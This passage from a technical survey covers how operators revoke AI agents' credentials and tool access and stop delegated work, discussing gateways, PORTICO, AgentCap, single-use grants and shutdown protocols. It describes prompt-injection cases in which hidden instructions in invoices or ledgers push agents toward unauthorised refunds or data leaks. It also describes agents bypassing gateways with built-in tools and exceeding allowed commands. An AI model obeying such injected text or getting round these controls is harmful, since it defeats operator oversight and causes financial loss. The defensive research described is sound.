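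The count is of little use for actions that do serious harm the first time. If a single call can issue a large refund, even a five-second delay in revocation is too long, and the operator needs a check in front of the service that lets it block calls itself.

### The methods compared

Forwarders, derivation trees and CHERI sweeps all act on one machine, where a single program or kernel controls every route to the resource and can therefore report when a revocation has finished. The cloud services in this comparison enforce permissions at many points and do not tell customers when a revocation has reached every point. An operator can confirm that the provider has recorded the change, then watch for requests that still succeed.

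The methods also affect delegates differently. Disabling a forwarder cuts off delegates too, as does deleting an API key, though after a delay. A denial in AWS affects only the sessions that match its condition, so the operator must have labelled sessions that the agent opened for others in advance to catch them. The table applies when the operator has done the preparation each method needs, and it doesn't cover work that a service accepted before the revocation.

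| Method | What it cuts | Time to effect | Delegates | Selectivity | Confirmation of completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwarder | The route through the forwarder | Next message, on one machine | All who received the forwarder lose access | One grant, if it has its own forwarder | The forwarder's switch is off |
| seL4 derivation tree | All capabilities derived from the chosen one | When the revoke operation finishes | Their derived copies disappear | One grant, if it has its own badge | The operation finishes, except in two cases that designers should rule out |
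| CHERI sweep (Cornucopia Reloaded) | All pointers to a freed block in one process | End of the sweep, often well under a second once it starts | All holders in the process lose access | One block, not one holder | The epoch counter shows a full sweep |
| AWS deny policy | The permissions of matching sessions, while the credential stays valid | May take a few minutes | Sessions under other roles continue unless the policy covers them | By issue time, session name, source identity or role | The policy is on record, with no report from each server |
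| OAuth revocation, opaque token | The token at the authorization server | Next introspection | Copies of the token fail; other tokens depend on the server | One token | The authorization server's record only |
| OAuth revocation, self-contained token | The authorization server's record of the token | When the token expires | Copies work until expiry | One token | The expiry time |
| Entra CAE | A user's or program's CAE tokens at participating services | Seconds to 5 minutes to first refusal; Microsoft allows 15 | Delegates with their own identity keep access | One user or service principal | None visible; a refusal may precede further acceptances |
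| Google API key deletion | The key and all its copies | About 8 to 23 minutes in Leon's trials | All who use the key eventually lose access | One key, with everyone who shares it | "Done" covers the record, not every server |

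## Revoking tools at the agent's own interface

An operator cannot make Google's servers refuse a deleted key any sooner, but it can avoid giving the agent the key. It does this by putting a gateway, a program that holds the credentials, between the model and the tools. The operator controls the gateway, which allows or refuses each call, so when the operator revokes a tool there, the agent's next call to that tool fails.

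### A gateway that holds the credentials

In the gateway that *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes, the agent refers to each secret by a placeholder name. If the accounts agent sent a scanned page to Google through such a gateway, the call would go like this:

1. The model writes a tool call with a placeholder, such as `SCAN_KEY`, where the API key belongs.
2. The gateway checks whether its policy allows this agent to make this call.
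3. If so, the gateway replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the call.
4. The gateway passes Google's answer back to the agent.

The placeholder is a handle, a name that works only at the gateway and only while the gateway's records allow it. The gateway works like a forwarder, but for services that accept bearer tokens. Google takes 8 to 23 minutes to retire an older key, but this delay no longer prolongs the agent's access, because the agent never had the key. The delay still matters if someone steals the key from the gateway, which now holds every credential and needs to be protected accordingly.

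The gateway can also log which handle someone tried to use after a revocation. Google's console could not show this for deleted keys. The operator needs the agent's old record to interpret such a log. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* therefore recommends marking agents as registered, active, suspended or retired, so that operators can revoke an agent's access without deleting its history.

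A gateway controls only the calls that pass through it. Many agent programs come with their own tools for running commands, editing files and fetching web pages, and a model that has lost a tool at the gateway may use those instead. *aiAuthZ* ranks three remedies from weakest to strongest. The first is a program that scans the agent's configuration and reports an error if built-in tools overlap with the gateway's. The second is a network whose only exit is the gateway, with no access to the host's files for the agent. The third is to keep all secrets on the gateway, so that a tool that bypasses it cannot get them.

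The ranking suits services that require a credential. Deleting a local file requires no secret, so keeping secrets on the gateway doesn't prevent it, but removing access to the host's files does. An operator should use both. A list of forbidden commands is a poor substitute. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) surveys 39 papers, one of which tested 1,709 such lists from public code. Between 69.0% and 98.6% of the lists could be bypassed, depending on the kind of bypass.

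Calls to server tools, such as web searches that Anthropic runs, don't pass through the operator's gateway either. The operator has to leave those tools out of its requests to Anthropic.

### Names and secrets in the conversation

After the operator revokes the scanning tool, the agent's conversation history may still contain the placeholder `SCAN_KEY`, and the model may try to use it again. This is harmless because the gateway rejects the attempt. Copying the placeholder into another program doesn't give access either.

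If the history contains the key itself, everyone who can read the history has a working copy. A sub-agent might receive it in a summary, or a log might store it. The model can also pass it to any tool that sends text, including one suggested in a hidden instruction. The gateway cannot disable these copies, so the operator has to revoke the key at Google and wait for the revocation to take effect. Keys and other secrets must therefore stay out of everything the model reads, including tool results. If a tool returns a web address that contains an access token, the gateway should keep the address and give the model a handle for it.

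Disabling a tool's handle stops old text from causing harm through that tool, but not through other tools the agent can still use. *Revoked but Still Authoritative* (2026) tested agents whose memory returned an already revoked policy. The tools were decoys that looked real to the model and recorded every attempt to use them. In one scenario, the agent was allowed to run diagnostic commands, but in 2 of 90 trials without a defence it also wrote its own short programs. Two controls that acted before the agent read anything reduced every measure of harm to the baseline. A guardrail at the tool made no statistically detectable difference.

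That experiment concerned revoked text, not revoked credentials, so its finding is a warning about guardrails but doesn't count against dead handles. If the accounts agent reads an old note saying "refund without approval", it can't act on the note through a revoked refund tool, but it can still do harm through a command line that the operator forgot to close. The operator should revoke the permission first, because that works whatever the model reads, and then remove the note.

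### PORTICO's task contract

Most operators grant an agent its tools for a whole task, although it may need some of them for only a few minutes. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of what agents store between sessions, found that researchers usually treat credentials as configuration. It found almost no work on retiring a token once the authority behind it has lapsed.

PORTICO, published in June 2026, is an attempt to do so for coding agents, which read and change the files of a software project. Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *Lingering Authority*, uses the title phrase for a temporary permission that remains available after the reason for it has ended. PORTICO sits between the model and the tools, and it works from a task contract that people write before the task starts. In the paper's main example, the agent has to pass an optional timeout setting from one part of a program to another. The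 contract says roughly this:

```
from the start:   src/api.py             read and write
                  tests/test_api.py      read and write
on request:       src/serialization.py   read and write
                  tests/test_serialization.py   read
request ends:     when tests pass, the subgoal is complete
                  or the phase of work ends
never:            read notes/packaging.md
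                  write requirements.txt
                  contact any network host
```

PORTICO turns the contract into four sets of rules. The initial envelope lists what the agent may do from the start. Grant rules state what it may request later, closure rules state which events end each grant, and global denials override everything else.

The agent's actions then go through a cycle of request, grant, invoke and closure. In a request, the model asks PORTICO to apply one of the grant rules, but it cannot add a rule. If a rule matches, PORTICO creates handles for the files the rule covers and offers them to the model on the next turn. The request itself opens no file. To invoke a tool, the model presents a handle, and PORTICO checks it before the tool runs. At closure, PORTICO removes the handles from the list of tools and rejects any later call that uses them.

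Each handle belongs to one task and one epoch, and covers a particular resource, privilege and effect. A handle for reading a file can't be used to change it. For a requested action $\alpha$, the check is

$$\text{permitted}(\alpha) = \text{no global denial} \,\land\, \text{right phase} \,\land\, (\text{initial} \lor \text{live grant}).$$

Closing the grant makes the last term false for every action that relied on it. The serialization file stays within reach for the whole task, but the model can use it only during the grant. A sandbox, by contrast, limits which files a program can reach at all.

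### The timeout example, step by step

| Step | What the model does | What PORTICO does |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Starts the task | Offers the API file, its test and the program that runs the test |
| 1 | Tries to read the packaging notes | Refuses, because no grant rule covers them |
| 2 | Requests the serialization file | Creates handles for the next turn |
| 3 | Reads and edits the file through the handles | Permits both |
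| 4 | Runs the tests, which pass | Closes the grant and removes the handles |
| 5 | Tries an old serialization handle again | Refuses, because the handle is stale |
| 6 | Tries the packaging notes again | Refuses |

At step 5, the model can still output the serialization file's name, and the file is still on disk. But the name works only if PORTICO can match it to a live handle.

Step 4 depends on who reports that the tests have passed. PORTICO accepts the test result because it runs the tests itself. It also lets the workflow management software or an authenticated person close the grant. If the model writes that the subgoal is complete, PORTICO only logs the statement. The model cannot reopen a closed grant by asking again, because reopening requires a new trusted event, such as a human approval or a new phase of work. Without this rule, a model influenced by a hidden instruction could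 regain its access in one turn.

A similar contract could let the accounts agent read billing records from the start and request access to the refund tool for one customer at a time. That access would end when the tool confirmed the payment.

### The comparison with a system that does not revoke

To isolate the effect of closure, Santos-Grueiro compared PORTICO with a system that was identical except that it never closed a grant. Both started with the same envelope and issued the same grants on the same turns. In ten runs, both completed every task and stayed within the contract. When the agent tried to reread a file after the grant should have ended, PORTICO refused every time, while the other system always allowed it.

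Another test replayed old handles to write to files. PORTICO executed 0 of 6 forbidden writes, and the system without revocation executed 6 of 6. Santos-Grueiro then gave a live model, Qwen3-Coder 30B, a working handle in six cases covering files, the version-control program git and network connections. The model used the handle once legitimately and then received a malicious instruction to use it again after closure. PORTICO again executed 0 of 6 forbidden uses, and the system without revocation executed 6 of 6.

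As statistics, these numbers would be weak. If the ten runs were independent trials of a random process, ten refusals would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a failure rate as high as

$$1 - 0.05^{1/10} \approx 26\%,$$

and six refusals with one as high as 39%. But a check on a handle has no random element. The system without revocation accepts old handles because nothing in it closes them, so the contrast was predictable. Santos-Grueiro describes the forbidden-write test as a check that the program conforms to its protocol, which is a fair reading. The reason to expect an eleventh refusal is the design, provided that its assumptions hold.

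### Hiding a tool or refusing its calls

PORTICO both hides a closed permission from the model and refuses calls that use it. Santos-Grueiro also compared it with a version that kept showing the model a broad list of possible actions but applied the same checks to each call. In 20 runs, neither version executed a forbidden action, so refusal alone was enough for security.

On this evidence, hiding a revoked tool has no consistent effect on how many forbidden proposals the model makes. In those 20 runs, PORTICO blocked 67 forbidden proposals, compared with 84 when the model could see the broad list. In eight other episodes the order reversed, with 48 for PORTICO and 39 for the broad list. An operator should never rely on hiding, but it is still sensible because a model that sees a revoked tool may waste turns on it.

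How well refusal works depends on the rules that determine what is refused. A third version also refused stale handles but had looser rules about neighbouring files. It finished the task in all 20 runs, compared with 5 for PORTICO, but executed ten forbidden actions.

### What PORTICO costs and assumes

Revocation can stop legitimate work. In one set of 185 runs on tasks that often needed a temporary grant, the agent completed 161 under PORTICO and 180 with a fixed list of allowed tools. When Santos-Grueiro removed grants and limited the agent to its initial envelope, it completed only 21% of the tasks.

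The results on real software are less favourable to PORTICO. In the main test on 14 tasks from public Python projects, all six systems, including one with unrestricted access, completed every task without a forbidden action. The test therefore showed that PORTICO's grants worked on real projects, but it could not show any gain in security. PORTICO succeeded in 31 of 42 supplementary combinations of task and model, while the version without revocation succeeded in all 42. Some contracts closed a grant too early, and some models never requested a new one.

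The guarantee also has conditions:

- Every tool call must pass through PORTICO. A command or network connection that bypasses it is outside the guarantee.
- The catalogue of tools must correctly translate each call into the files and effects involved. This is hardest for command lines, where one line can do many things. PORTICO refuses commands it cannot classify, or asks for explicit approval.
- The system must handle one request at a time, as it did in the tests, or check each handle again just before the effect.
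- The contract must be right. When Santos-Grueiro deliberately added the packaging notes to a grant rule, PORTICO allowed the agent to read them.

In most of the experiments, the same contract controlled the agent and defined what counted as a violation, so a low violation rate is partly true by definition. The tests of reuse after closure have less of this problem because they used separate scoring files that PORTICO never read. Santos-Grueiro did not measure how long contracts take to write. Rashidi found no benchmark that researchers had used to compare permission systems like PORTICO with sandboxes.

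### Short expiry and AgentCap

A permission that expires by itself needs no revocation message. The operator still has to choose how long it lasts, and Microsoft's experience with short-lived tokens suggests that very frequent renewal makes services less reliable. *AGENTCAP* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) presents a system of the same name that avoids renewals by issuing a separate token for each proposed call. In the paper's banking example, a token for sending money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call.

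The call limit matters more than the 30 seconds. Adding a limit of $b$ calls to the earlier formula, for $r$ calls per second over $w$ seconds, gives at most

$$N = \min(b,\; r \times w)$$

successful calls. At two calls per second, a 30-second token with no call limit would allow 60 payments. With a limit of one, it allows one.

Before AgentCap issues a token, it checks the agent, the session and the arguments of the call. The token is signed, so a server could verify it without asking the issuer, as with the self-contained tokens in Entra. AgentCap's gateway still checks current records for revocation and remaining calls before it forwards anything, so a revoked token fails on its next use instead of staying valid until it expires. An agent can pass on a token with the same rights, or with a shorter life and lower limit, and the gateway checks every token in the chain back to the original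 for revocation. Revoking the accounts agent's token would also disable one that it had passed to the sub-agent, but not the sub-agent's separate permission from customer service.

AgentCap can also revoke without a person. It gives each agent a trust score $t$ between 0 and 1, and updates it after each result:

$$t' = 0.7\,t \ \text{ after a refusal or abnormal result}, \qquad t' = t + 0.01\,(1-t) \ \text{ after a normal one}.$$

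Three bad results in a row lower an agent's score from 0.8 to 0.560, then 0.392, then 0.274. The agent loses its permission to write after the second and all its permissions after the third. After a single bad result, an agent needs 79 normal ones to get back to 0.8, the score required by the example rule for sending money, so one mistaken refusal could keep the accounts agent from paying refunds for some time. The legitimate request in each trial still went through in all 23 settings that Suresh and Gao tried, but one request per trial is weak evidence of how a busy agent would fare.

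AgentCap was tested against hidden instructions on AgentDojo, a set of simulated office and banking tasks with 949 attacks. It reduced the share of attacks that succeeded from 45.63% to 5.09% with GPT-4o and from 33.23% to zero with GPT-5.4. When nobody was attacking, the agents completed 3.1 and 7.2 percentage points fewer tasks, respectively, with AgentCap than without it. Each figure comes from a single run. Creating a token took about 67 microseconds and verifying one about 80, so the checks add almost no time to a call.

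These results are mostly about which calls AgentCap refuses to authorise, not about revocation. Suresh and Gao include software tests for revocation but report no separate experiment in which an agent tries to reuse a revoked token. The results do show why expiry and call limits are not enough by themselves. In one scenario, a system with only those two controls let eight calls through before reaching the call limit. AgentCap blocked all three malicious calls and completed the intended work.

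Much of that protection comes from a rule that the recipient of a payment must appear in a trusted source. The accounts agent learns who was overcharged by reading invoices, which it cannot trust, so the operator would have to designate another source, such as the customer database, and have the gateway check each recipient against it.

*A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (Acharya and Gupta, 2026) proposes similar signed, expiring permissions for each tool. Acharya and Gupta have not built or tested the system, and the checks they list before a call include expiry but not revocation. When someone approves a tool, the gateway also stores a hash, a short fingerprint computed from the tool's description, and checks it against the current description before each call. If the description has changed, the approval no longer applies. This check is useful, but it cannot detect a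 change in what the tool does if the description stays the same.

### Tokens bound to a key, and the Agent Access Model

A thief can use a bearer token from any machine. A service can prevent this by also requiring proof that the sender holds a particular private key. Silverlock's *The Agent Access Model*, a design from the internet company Cloudflare, gives that key to the harness, the software that carries out the model's tool calls, and never to the model itself. A token that leaks into a log or a conversation is then useless without that key.

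The binding also lets the operator revoke access by stopping the harness from signing or by destroying the only copy of the key. Nobody can then create a new proof, even if the service would otherwise accept the token for another hour. But while the harness keeps signing, the binding doesn't protect against a misled model, because a malicious call arrives with a valid proof. The harness therefore still has to decide which calls to sign.

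Silverlock's design does this for each task. A template sets the most that the task may do, and permissions can only shrink while it runs. If the agent needs something more, someone has to authorise a new task. What shrinks them is called the Trust Ratchet, and its main purpose is to stop an agent from leaking data after it has read something sensitive. Suppose an agent requests a confidential report:

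1. The harness fetches the report but keeps it from the model.
2. The system records a new, narrower set of permissions, for example one without access to outside companies.
3. Each enforcement point stops using the old permissions, clears its stored decisions and acknowledges the change.
4. When every acknowledgement has arrived, the harness gives the model the report.

The model gets the report only after every acknowledgement has arrived. The agent therefore waits out the propagation delay, but one broken component can stop the task. The cloud services don't offer customers this kind of confirmation.

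In Silverlock's example, a finance agent later reads a ledger entry containing a hidden instruction to send the full account history to a payment company's support desk. The task originally allowed support requests, but the ratchet removed that permission before the agent read the ledger. The harness blocks the call, and the network separately blocks a direct connection. An operator could use the same method to withdraw the accounts agent's refund tool before the model reads a supplier's invoice. Refunds would then need a new task, which should receive checked figures instead of the invoice.

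The Agent Access Model is a reference architecture, and Silverlock reports no measurements of it. Several of its parts rely on existing standards, but the ratchet does not. Like PORTICO, the model depends on every call and connection passing through the enforcement points. Silverlock says the problem of an agent serving several people with different permissions remains unsolved.

### Single-use grants with a shared record

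A signed token marked "valid for one refund" cannot by itself prevent a second refund. If a company runs two copies of its gateway and each keeps its own list of used tokens, each will accept the same token once. To prevent this, both copies have to check the same list, and that list has to survive a crash.

Schrock (2026), in *Bounded Capability Receipts and Durable Spend Control for Agent Actions*, sets out such a protocol for grants with a budget. It is an individual draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, which publishes internet standards, and it has no official standing. For each grant, a shared database keeps

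$$\text{remaining} = \text{total} - \text{consumed} - \text{reserved}.$$

Suppose the accounts agent has a grant of $2,500 and requests a $400 refund. The gateway reserves $400 under a unique operation number, which leaves $2,100 for other refunds. Just before the gateway calls the refund tool, the database moves the $400 from reserved to consumed. If the agent or a thief presents that operation number again, the database refuses it, regardless of how the first attempt ended.

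A refund call that gets no answer is difficult to handle because the tool may have paid, or the request may never have arrived. Schrock's protocol counts the $400 as consumed unless someone can prove that the call never left the gateway. This may waste some of the budget, but the total paid out under the grant cannot exceed $2,500. The customer could still receive the refund twice if the agent tried again under a new operation number, because $2,100 remains. The draft therefore tells callers to look up the original operation after a timeout instead of starting a new one. A single-use grant allows only one operation, so the database would refuse the second attempt.

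The grant also needs protection against theft. In the draft's basic method, the holder presents a secret number, and Schrock acknowledges that anyone who learns it can spend what remains of the grant. In the stronger method, the holder uses a private key to sign each operation, including its amount.

| Choice | Effect of revoking | What someone with a stolen copy can do |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the tool from the model | None at the enforcement point | Whatever the credential still allows |
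| Refuse calls at the gateway | The next call through the gateway fails | Nothing with a revoked handle; a key stolen from the gateway works until the service refuses it |
| Short expiry, with no other check | None until the permission expires | Use it until it expires |
| Token bound to the harness's key | The harness stops signing, so new requests fail | Nothing without the key |
| Single-use grant in a shared record | The record refuses the next operation | At most one operation, and only with the holder's secret or key |

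An operator can combine all five. For the accounts agent's refunds, the most valuable pair is a gateway that blocks calls and a shared record of single-use grants, because even one wrong payment does harm.

### The race between a check and its effect

All of these systems check a permission and then act on it, and a revocation can arrive in between:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:40:00.0 | The gateway checks the agent's refund grant and finds it valid |
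| 09:40:00.2 | The operator revokes the grant |
| 09:40:00.5 | The gateway calls the refund tool, which pays |

A payment can still go through after the operator's screen shows a revocation. Programmers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race. seL4 has the same weakness when a message is already waiting at a busy service. Rashidi traces several problems in coding agents to permissions that software checks once and then trusts indefinitely. One flaw, which Anthropic has fixed, let its coding agent, Claude Code, run a project's code before the user had agreed to trust the project.

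PORTICO avoided the race in its tests by finishing each request before starting the next. Santos-Grueiro says a system that handles simultaneous requests must either put the revocation and the effect in a definite order or check the handle again immediately before the effect. Otherwise, revocation prevents only new approvals.

A second check helps only if nothing can come between it and the decision to proceed. Schrock's protocol therefore puts both in one database transaction, a group of steps that the database carries out as a unit:

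```
in one transaction:
    if the grant is revoked or expired, or the epoch has changed:
        release the reservation and stop
    otherwise:
        record that the call has begun
        move the amount from reserved to consumed
then call the refund tool
```

If the revocation reaches the database first, the transaction stops the refund. Otherwise the refund goes ahead, and the database shows that it began before the revocation, so the operator gets a definite list of the calls already in progress. A freeze does the same for many grants at once by raising the epoch number, which makes every reservation made under the old number fail its second check.

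This order exists only within one database. If a distant gateway works from a temporary local copy of the permissions, it may go on accepting calls after a freeze for as long as

$$w = \text{time left on the copy} + \text{clock uncertainty} + \text{local delay}.$$

With 10 seconds left, half a second of clock uncertainty and a local delay of 0.2 seconds, that comes to 10.7 seconds.

The details of a call can also change after the gateway checks it. The gateway might approve a refund of $40 and then send one for $4,000 because another part of the program altered the request. DPoP, the standard that Silverlock suggests for binding tokens to keys, does not prevent this, because its proof covers the web address and type of request but not the contents. In the Agent Access Model, the gateway freezes the complete request, checks the frozen version and sends that version.

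Facts outside the gateway are harder to hold constant. Customer service may have issued the refund a moment earlier, or a web page may change between the model's plan and its click. Rashidi describes a study in which rewriting prompts, monitoring for changes and combining tools together reduced the share of runs with such errors only from 12% to 8%. When the fact is in a database that the refund tool controls, the tool can do better by checking it in the same transaction as the payment.

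Even a perfect second check happens before the call leaves the gateway, so the gateway cannot stop a refund request once the refund tool has accepted it. The tool may queue the refund and pay it hours later.

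## Stopping delegated and already accepted work

The gateway also cannot recall a job that the accounts agent has already handed to its sub-agent. In September 2026, Zhu and Wang published a protocol built around a shutdown that fails for this reason. In the accounts department, it might go like this:

| Time | Event | What the operator sees |
|---|---|---|
| 09:38 | The agent queues a refund job, and the payment provider reserves the money | Nothing unusual |
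| 09:40 | The operator cancels the agent's task | "Cancellation acknowledged" |
| 09:41 | The operator revokes the agent's token for the refund tool | "Token revoked" |
| 09:42 | The agent's process exits | "Process ended" |
| 11:15 | The sub-agent picks up the job and completes the refund | A payment |

Every message on the operator's screen was true, but by 09:40 the refund depended only on a queue entry, a reservation and the sub-agent's own credential.

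Revoking the sub-agent and every other delegate too would have cut off customer service. Zhu and Wang add that doing so could still miss a job that had already moved to a system outside the operator's list of delegates.

### What cancelling a task promises

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) has two forms of cancellation. MCP's *Cancellation* (2025) lets either side send a notification asking the other to end an ordinary request that is still running. Longer work uses tasks, where the server returns a task ID instead of a result and the client checks back later. The Agentic AI Foundation, an industry body, traces tasks to the November 2025 MCP specification. They became an extension in the July 2026 version.

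Under Model Context Protocol's *Tasks*, a client asks to stop a task by sending a separate cancellation request. The server must acknowledge the request with an empty response, but it "is not obligated to actually stop the work". The task may still show as working after the acknowledgement, and it may end as completed if the work finishes before the server cancels it. The specification doesn't guarantee that the task will ever show as cancelled.

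Even that status describes only the request. If the tool behind it has already added a job to someone else's queue, cancelling the task doesn't remove the job. In the Model Context Protocol project's official C# library, a cancellation request sends the running tool a signal, which the tool's own code has to act on.

The specification also lets a client delete all its information about a task as soon as it sends the cancellation. This is reasonable if the client no longer needs the result, but an operator handling an incident should retain the task ID and keep checking until the task reaches a final status. The operator should also save that status, because a server may discard a task once its stated lifetime has passed.

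Agent2Agent (A2A) is a protocol through which agents hand tasks to each other, often across company boundaries. The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* includes the principle of "opaque execution", which means that agents can work together without revealing their plans or how their tools work. Zhu and Wang read version 1.0 as requiring an attempt to cancel a task, but no guarantee that all the underlying work has stopped. The protocol has an error message for tasks that cannot be cancelled. Google Cloud's *Method*, a reference page for its A2A service, says that clients should expect no more updates about a task after a successful cancellation. Without updates, an operator can't tell whether the task has stopped or is still running.

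Zhu and Wang don't treat this as a flaw in either protocol. No protocol could guarantee to stop everything, because a remote service may already have done something irreversible when the cancellation arrives. But they cite evidence that agent software often fails to stop work it could stop. By their account, Khan's *Stop Means Stop* (2026) found several forms of work that continued after a cancellation or timeout, and proposed an external gate that blocks effects after a cancellation.

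### Carriers and fences

Zhu and Wang list carriers that can preserve authority after an agent stops, including tasks, child processes, delegated credentials, sessions, queue entries, timers, scheduled jobs, reservations, retry records, operations in progress at a provider, and webhooks (automatic calls that one service makes to another when something happens). Some carriers create others. For example, if a schedule creates a refund job every morning, it will create another tomorrow even if the queue is emptied today.

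An operator can rarely find and delete every carrier before any of them acts. Once a fence is in place, the enforcement point rejects anything that relies on the revoked permission, whichever carrier delivers it. The operator still has to account for the carriers, but a forgotten timer can no longer trigger a refund through a fenced refund tool.

Zhu and Wang set out what each kind of service would have to provide:

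| Carrier | Fence and evidence needed | What leaves the outcome uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| MCP task | A fence where the tool's effects happen, the task's final status, and an account of any work it passed on | An acknowledgement with nothing else |
| A2A task | A final status or proof of a fence, and a record of tasks passed to other agents | No support for cancellation, or no list of subtasks |
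| Credential | Refusal by the issuer, a known limit on propagation delay, and closure of derived credentials | Unknown derived credentials, or servers that rely on cached decisions |
| Queue or schedule | A check of the epoch on entry, a record of messages without gaps, and a final receipt for each accepted message | A forgotten schedule, or a consumer that doesn't check |
| Reservation | A check both when reserving and when completing, with a final receipt | An ambiguous result, or another route to the same effect |

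The fence has to be at or before the last authorization check. Suppose the payment provider checks permission when it reserves a refund but not when it completes one. A fence at completion would need a check that doesn't exist. The operator can fence new reservations, but it has to treat every existing reservation as a refund the provider has already accepted.

### The protocol in order

In Zhu and Wang's protocol, each shutdown concerns one root of authority, here the company's grant to the accounts agent. The grant has an epoch number, say 4, and a ledger records which epoch is current. The shutdown goes through these steps:

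1. **Retire the epoch.** In one transaction, the ledger retires epoch 4 and moves to epoch 5. It also freezes two lists. One, the manifest, names every service, queue and enforcement point that work under epoch 4 could reach. The other identifies every message already sent under epoch 4.
2. **Stop new grants.** From then on, nobody can create, delegate, reactivate or widen a permission under epoch 4. Moving to epoch 5 doesn't give the agent a new permission, which would need a separate decision.
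3. **Install fences.** Each enforcement point verifies that the ledger has retired the epoch, then records a fence in its own log.
4. **List the carriers.** Once its fence is in place, each service lists the carriers that are using authority from epoch 4.
5. **Settle each carrier.** The service ends it, shows that it can no longer cause an effect, produces a receipt for an effect accepted before the fence, or moves the work to another valid permission.
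6. **Reconcile messages between providers.** Every message on the frozen list must have a known outcome.
7. **Return a verdict.** A separate verifier checks the signed reports and returns quiescent, not quiescent or indeterminate.

Retiring the epoch doesn't install the fences, so there is a gap between steps 1 and 3:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:40:00 | The ledger retires epoch 4 |
| 09:40:03 | The refund tool accepts a refund under epoch 4 |
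| 09:40:05 | The refund tool installs its fence |
| 09:40:06 | The refund tool refuses the next refund under epoch 4 |

The protocol permits the refund at 09:40:03, but once the fence is in place, the tool must sign a receipt that identifies the refund, the permission behind it, and the positions of both the refund and the fence in the tool's log. The order of entries in that log determines which refunds came before the fence, so the protocol never has to compare clocks on different machines, which may disagree.

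The operator therefore learns exactly which refunds went through, but doesn't get the money back. *Revocation Statement* (2026), a working draft submitted to the Internet Engineering Task Force, proposes a signed notice of revocation that has a similar limit. The notice proves that someone revoked a permission, but it doesn't prove that every service received the notice, and it cannot undo effects that have already happened.

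The verifier returns "quiescent" only if every service on the manifest has reported, every fence is in place, and every carrier and message has an acceptable outcome. It returns "not quiescent" if the evidence shows a specific problem, such as a job still in the queue or a refund accepted after the fence. It returns "indeterminate" if it finds no specific problem but some evidence is missing, out of date or contradictory. If a job is still in the queue and the payment provider hasn't replied, the verdict is therefore "not quiescent".

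After a "not quiescent" verdict, the operator knows which job to stop or which refund to trace. After an "indeterminate" verdict, the operator has to get better evidence from a service or isolate that service. If a service signs two contradictory versions of the same report, that shutdown can never become quiescent, and the operator has to start another shutdown with a new set of evidence.

### Two empty queues and a message in transit

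Suppose the sub-agent's queue can pass refund jobs to an outside processor. The operator asks both systems whether they have any work left from the accounts agent:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 09:41:00 | The processor reports that it has no jobs, which is true |
| 09:41:01 | The queue sends its last job to the processor |
| 09:41:02 | The queue reports that it is empty, which is true |
| 09:41:03 | The job reaches the processor |

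An operator that combined the two reports would wrongly conclude that no work was left. Querying both systems at the same instant wouldn't help, because the job could be on the network then.

Zhu and Wang give each message a unique identifier. The sender records that it sent the message, and the receiving side records what happened to it. There are three acceptable outcomes: the receiver accepted the message into a carrier on its own list, a fence refused it, or it expired under a deadline that a service enforces. If $T$ is the frozen list of messages from step 1, the verifier requires

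$$\text{messages sent} = T = \text{messages with a known outcome}.$$

Accepting a job only moves the obligation to settle it to the receiver. In the example, the job would join the processor's list of carriers, and the processor would have to settle it before the verifier could return "quiescent".

The equation compares the identities of the jobs, so equal totals are not enough to satisfy it. Suppose the queue sends jobs $r_1$, $r_2$ and $r_3$, and the processor reports one outcome for $r_1$ and two for $r_2$. Both sides have three records, but $r_3$ has no reported outcome.

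This part of the protocol comes from research on distributed termination detection, which is the problem of telling when a computation spread over many machines has finished. Zhu and Wang credit Dijkstra and Scholten (1980), Chandy and Lamport (1985) and Mattern (1987). The classical condition is that every process is inactive and no message is in transit. Chandy and Lamport showed how to record a consistent picture of a running system, including the messages between machines. Mattern's method counts messages and works even if they arrive out of order.

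Revocation needs a different test from the classical one, which requires every process to stop. That requirement is too strict because the sub-agent can keep working for customer service after the accounts root is quiescent. The test can also pass too early, when every process is inactive but a timer is set to start a refund at midnight.

The frozen list is hard to produce in practice because it must contain every message sent under the old permission. Every system that passes on such work must record it in a way the ledger can include when it retires the epoch. A company can build this into its own queue but not into an outside processor's internal queues, and the MCP and A2A cancellation operations do not supply such a record.

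### Work with a second authorization

The sub-agent has permission from both the accounts department (A) and customer service (B). Zhu and Wang's protocol records every minimal set of permissions that would be enough for a job, and also which set the job is actually using. If the operator retires A, the sub-agent's jobs fare differently:

| Job | Sufficient permissions | In use | After A is retired |
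|---|---|---|---|
| A customer-service refund | B | B | Continues |
| A refund that both departments approved separately | A alone, or B alone | A | Can continue after a formal move to B |
| A large refund that needs both approvals | A and B together | A and B | Must stop |
| A refund requested only through accounts | A | A | Must stop |

The formal move prevents what Zhu and Wang call root laundering, in which the sub-agent would use its still-working credential from customer service for the accounts department's jobs. The protocol requires a new authorization decision under B for the specific job being moved. In a single transaction, the system makes this decision, replaces A with B in the job's record and issues a single-use receipt. The job must stay the same, and its effects cannot become wider. Jobs it has created don't automatically move with it.

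This check confirms that customer service's permission covers the refund, but not that anyone still wants it. If customer service has a broad permission to refund any customer, a refund that originated with the malicious invoice might pass. The operator should therefore refuse to move any job that it can trace to the invoice, even if the protocol would allow the move.

*VERA* uses its reachability formula to define and work out which agents lose access when an operator withdraws one grant. Revoking the recipient and everything below it is simpler, but it also cuts off agents that have another valid source of permission. Another simple method, revoking only the agents that one company can see, misses any delegates at other companies.

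*VERA* compares the methods using delegations recorded from 25 combinations of agent workflows and inputs, each run 20 times. It then simulates the withdrawal of 1,960 individual grants. Revoking everything below the recipient gave the right answer in 35.7% of cases, and revoking within one company did so in 49.0%. In 320 of the withdrawals, a shared agent had another valid permission. *VERA*'s method preserved that agent's access every time, while revoking everything below the recipient always removed it. *VERA*'s method scores perfectly because of how the paper defines the right answer, so the other methods' errors are the informative results. The workflows used real agent software, but the researchers designed them, so the results don't show how common such errors are in business.

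Withdrawing several grants at once causes a further problem. Suppose an incident leads the operator to withdraw both A's and B's grants to the sub-agent. If its software considers A's grant alone, the sub-agent keeps access through B. If it considers B's grant alone, the sub-agent keeps access through A. Combining the two answers would therefore leave the sub-agent with access, although it no longer has any valid permission. The software has to remove both grants first and then check what remains:

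$$\text{reach}(G) \setminus \text{reach}(G \setminus R),$$

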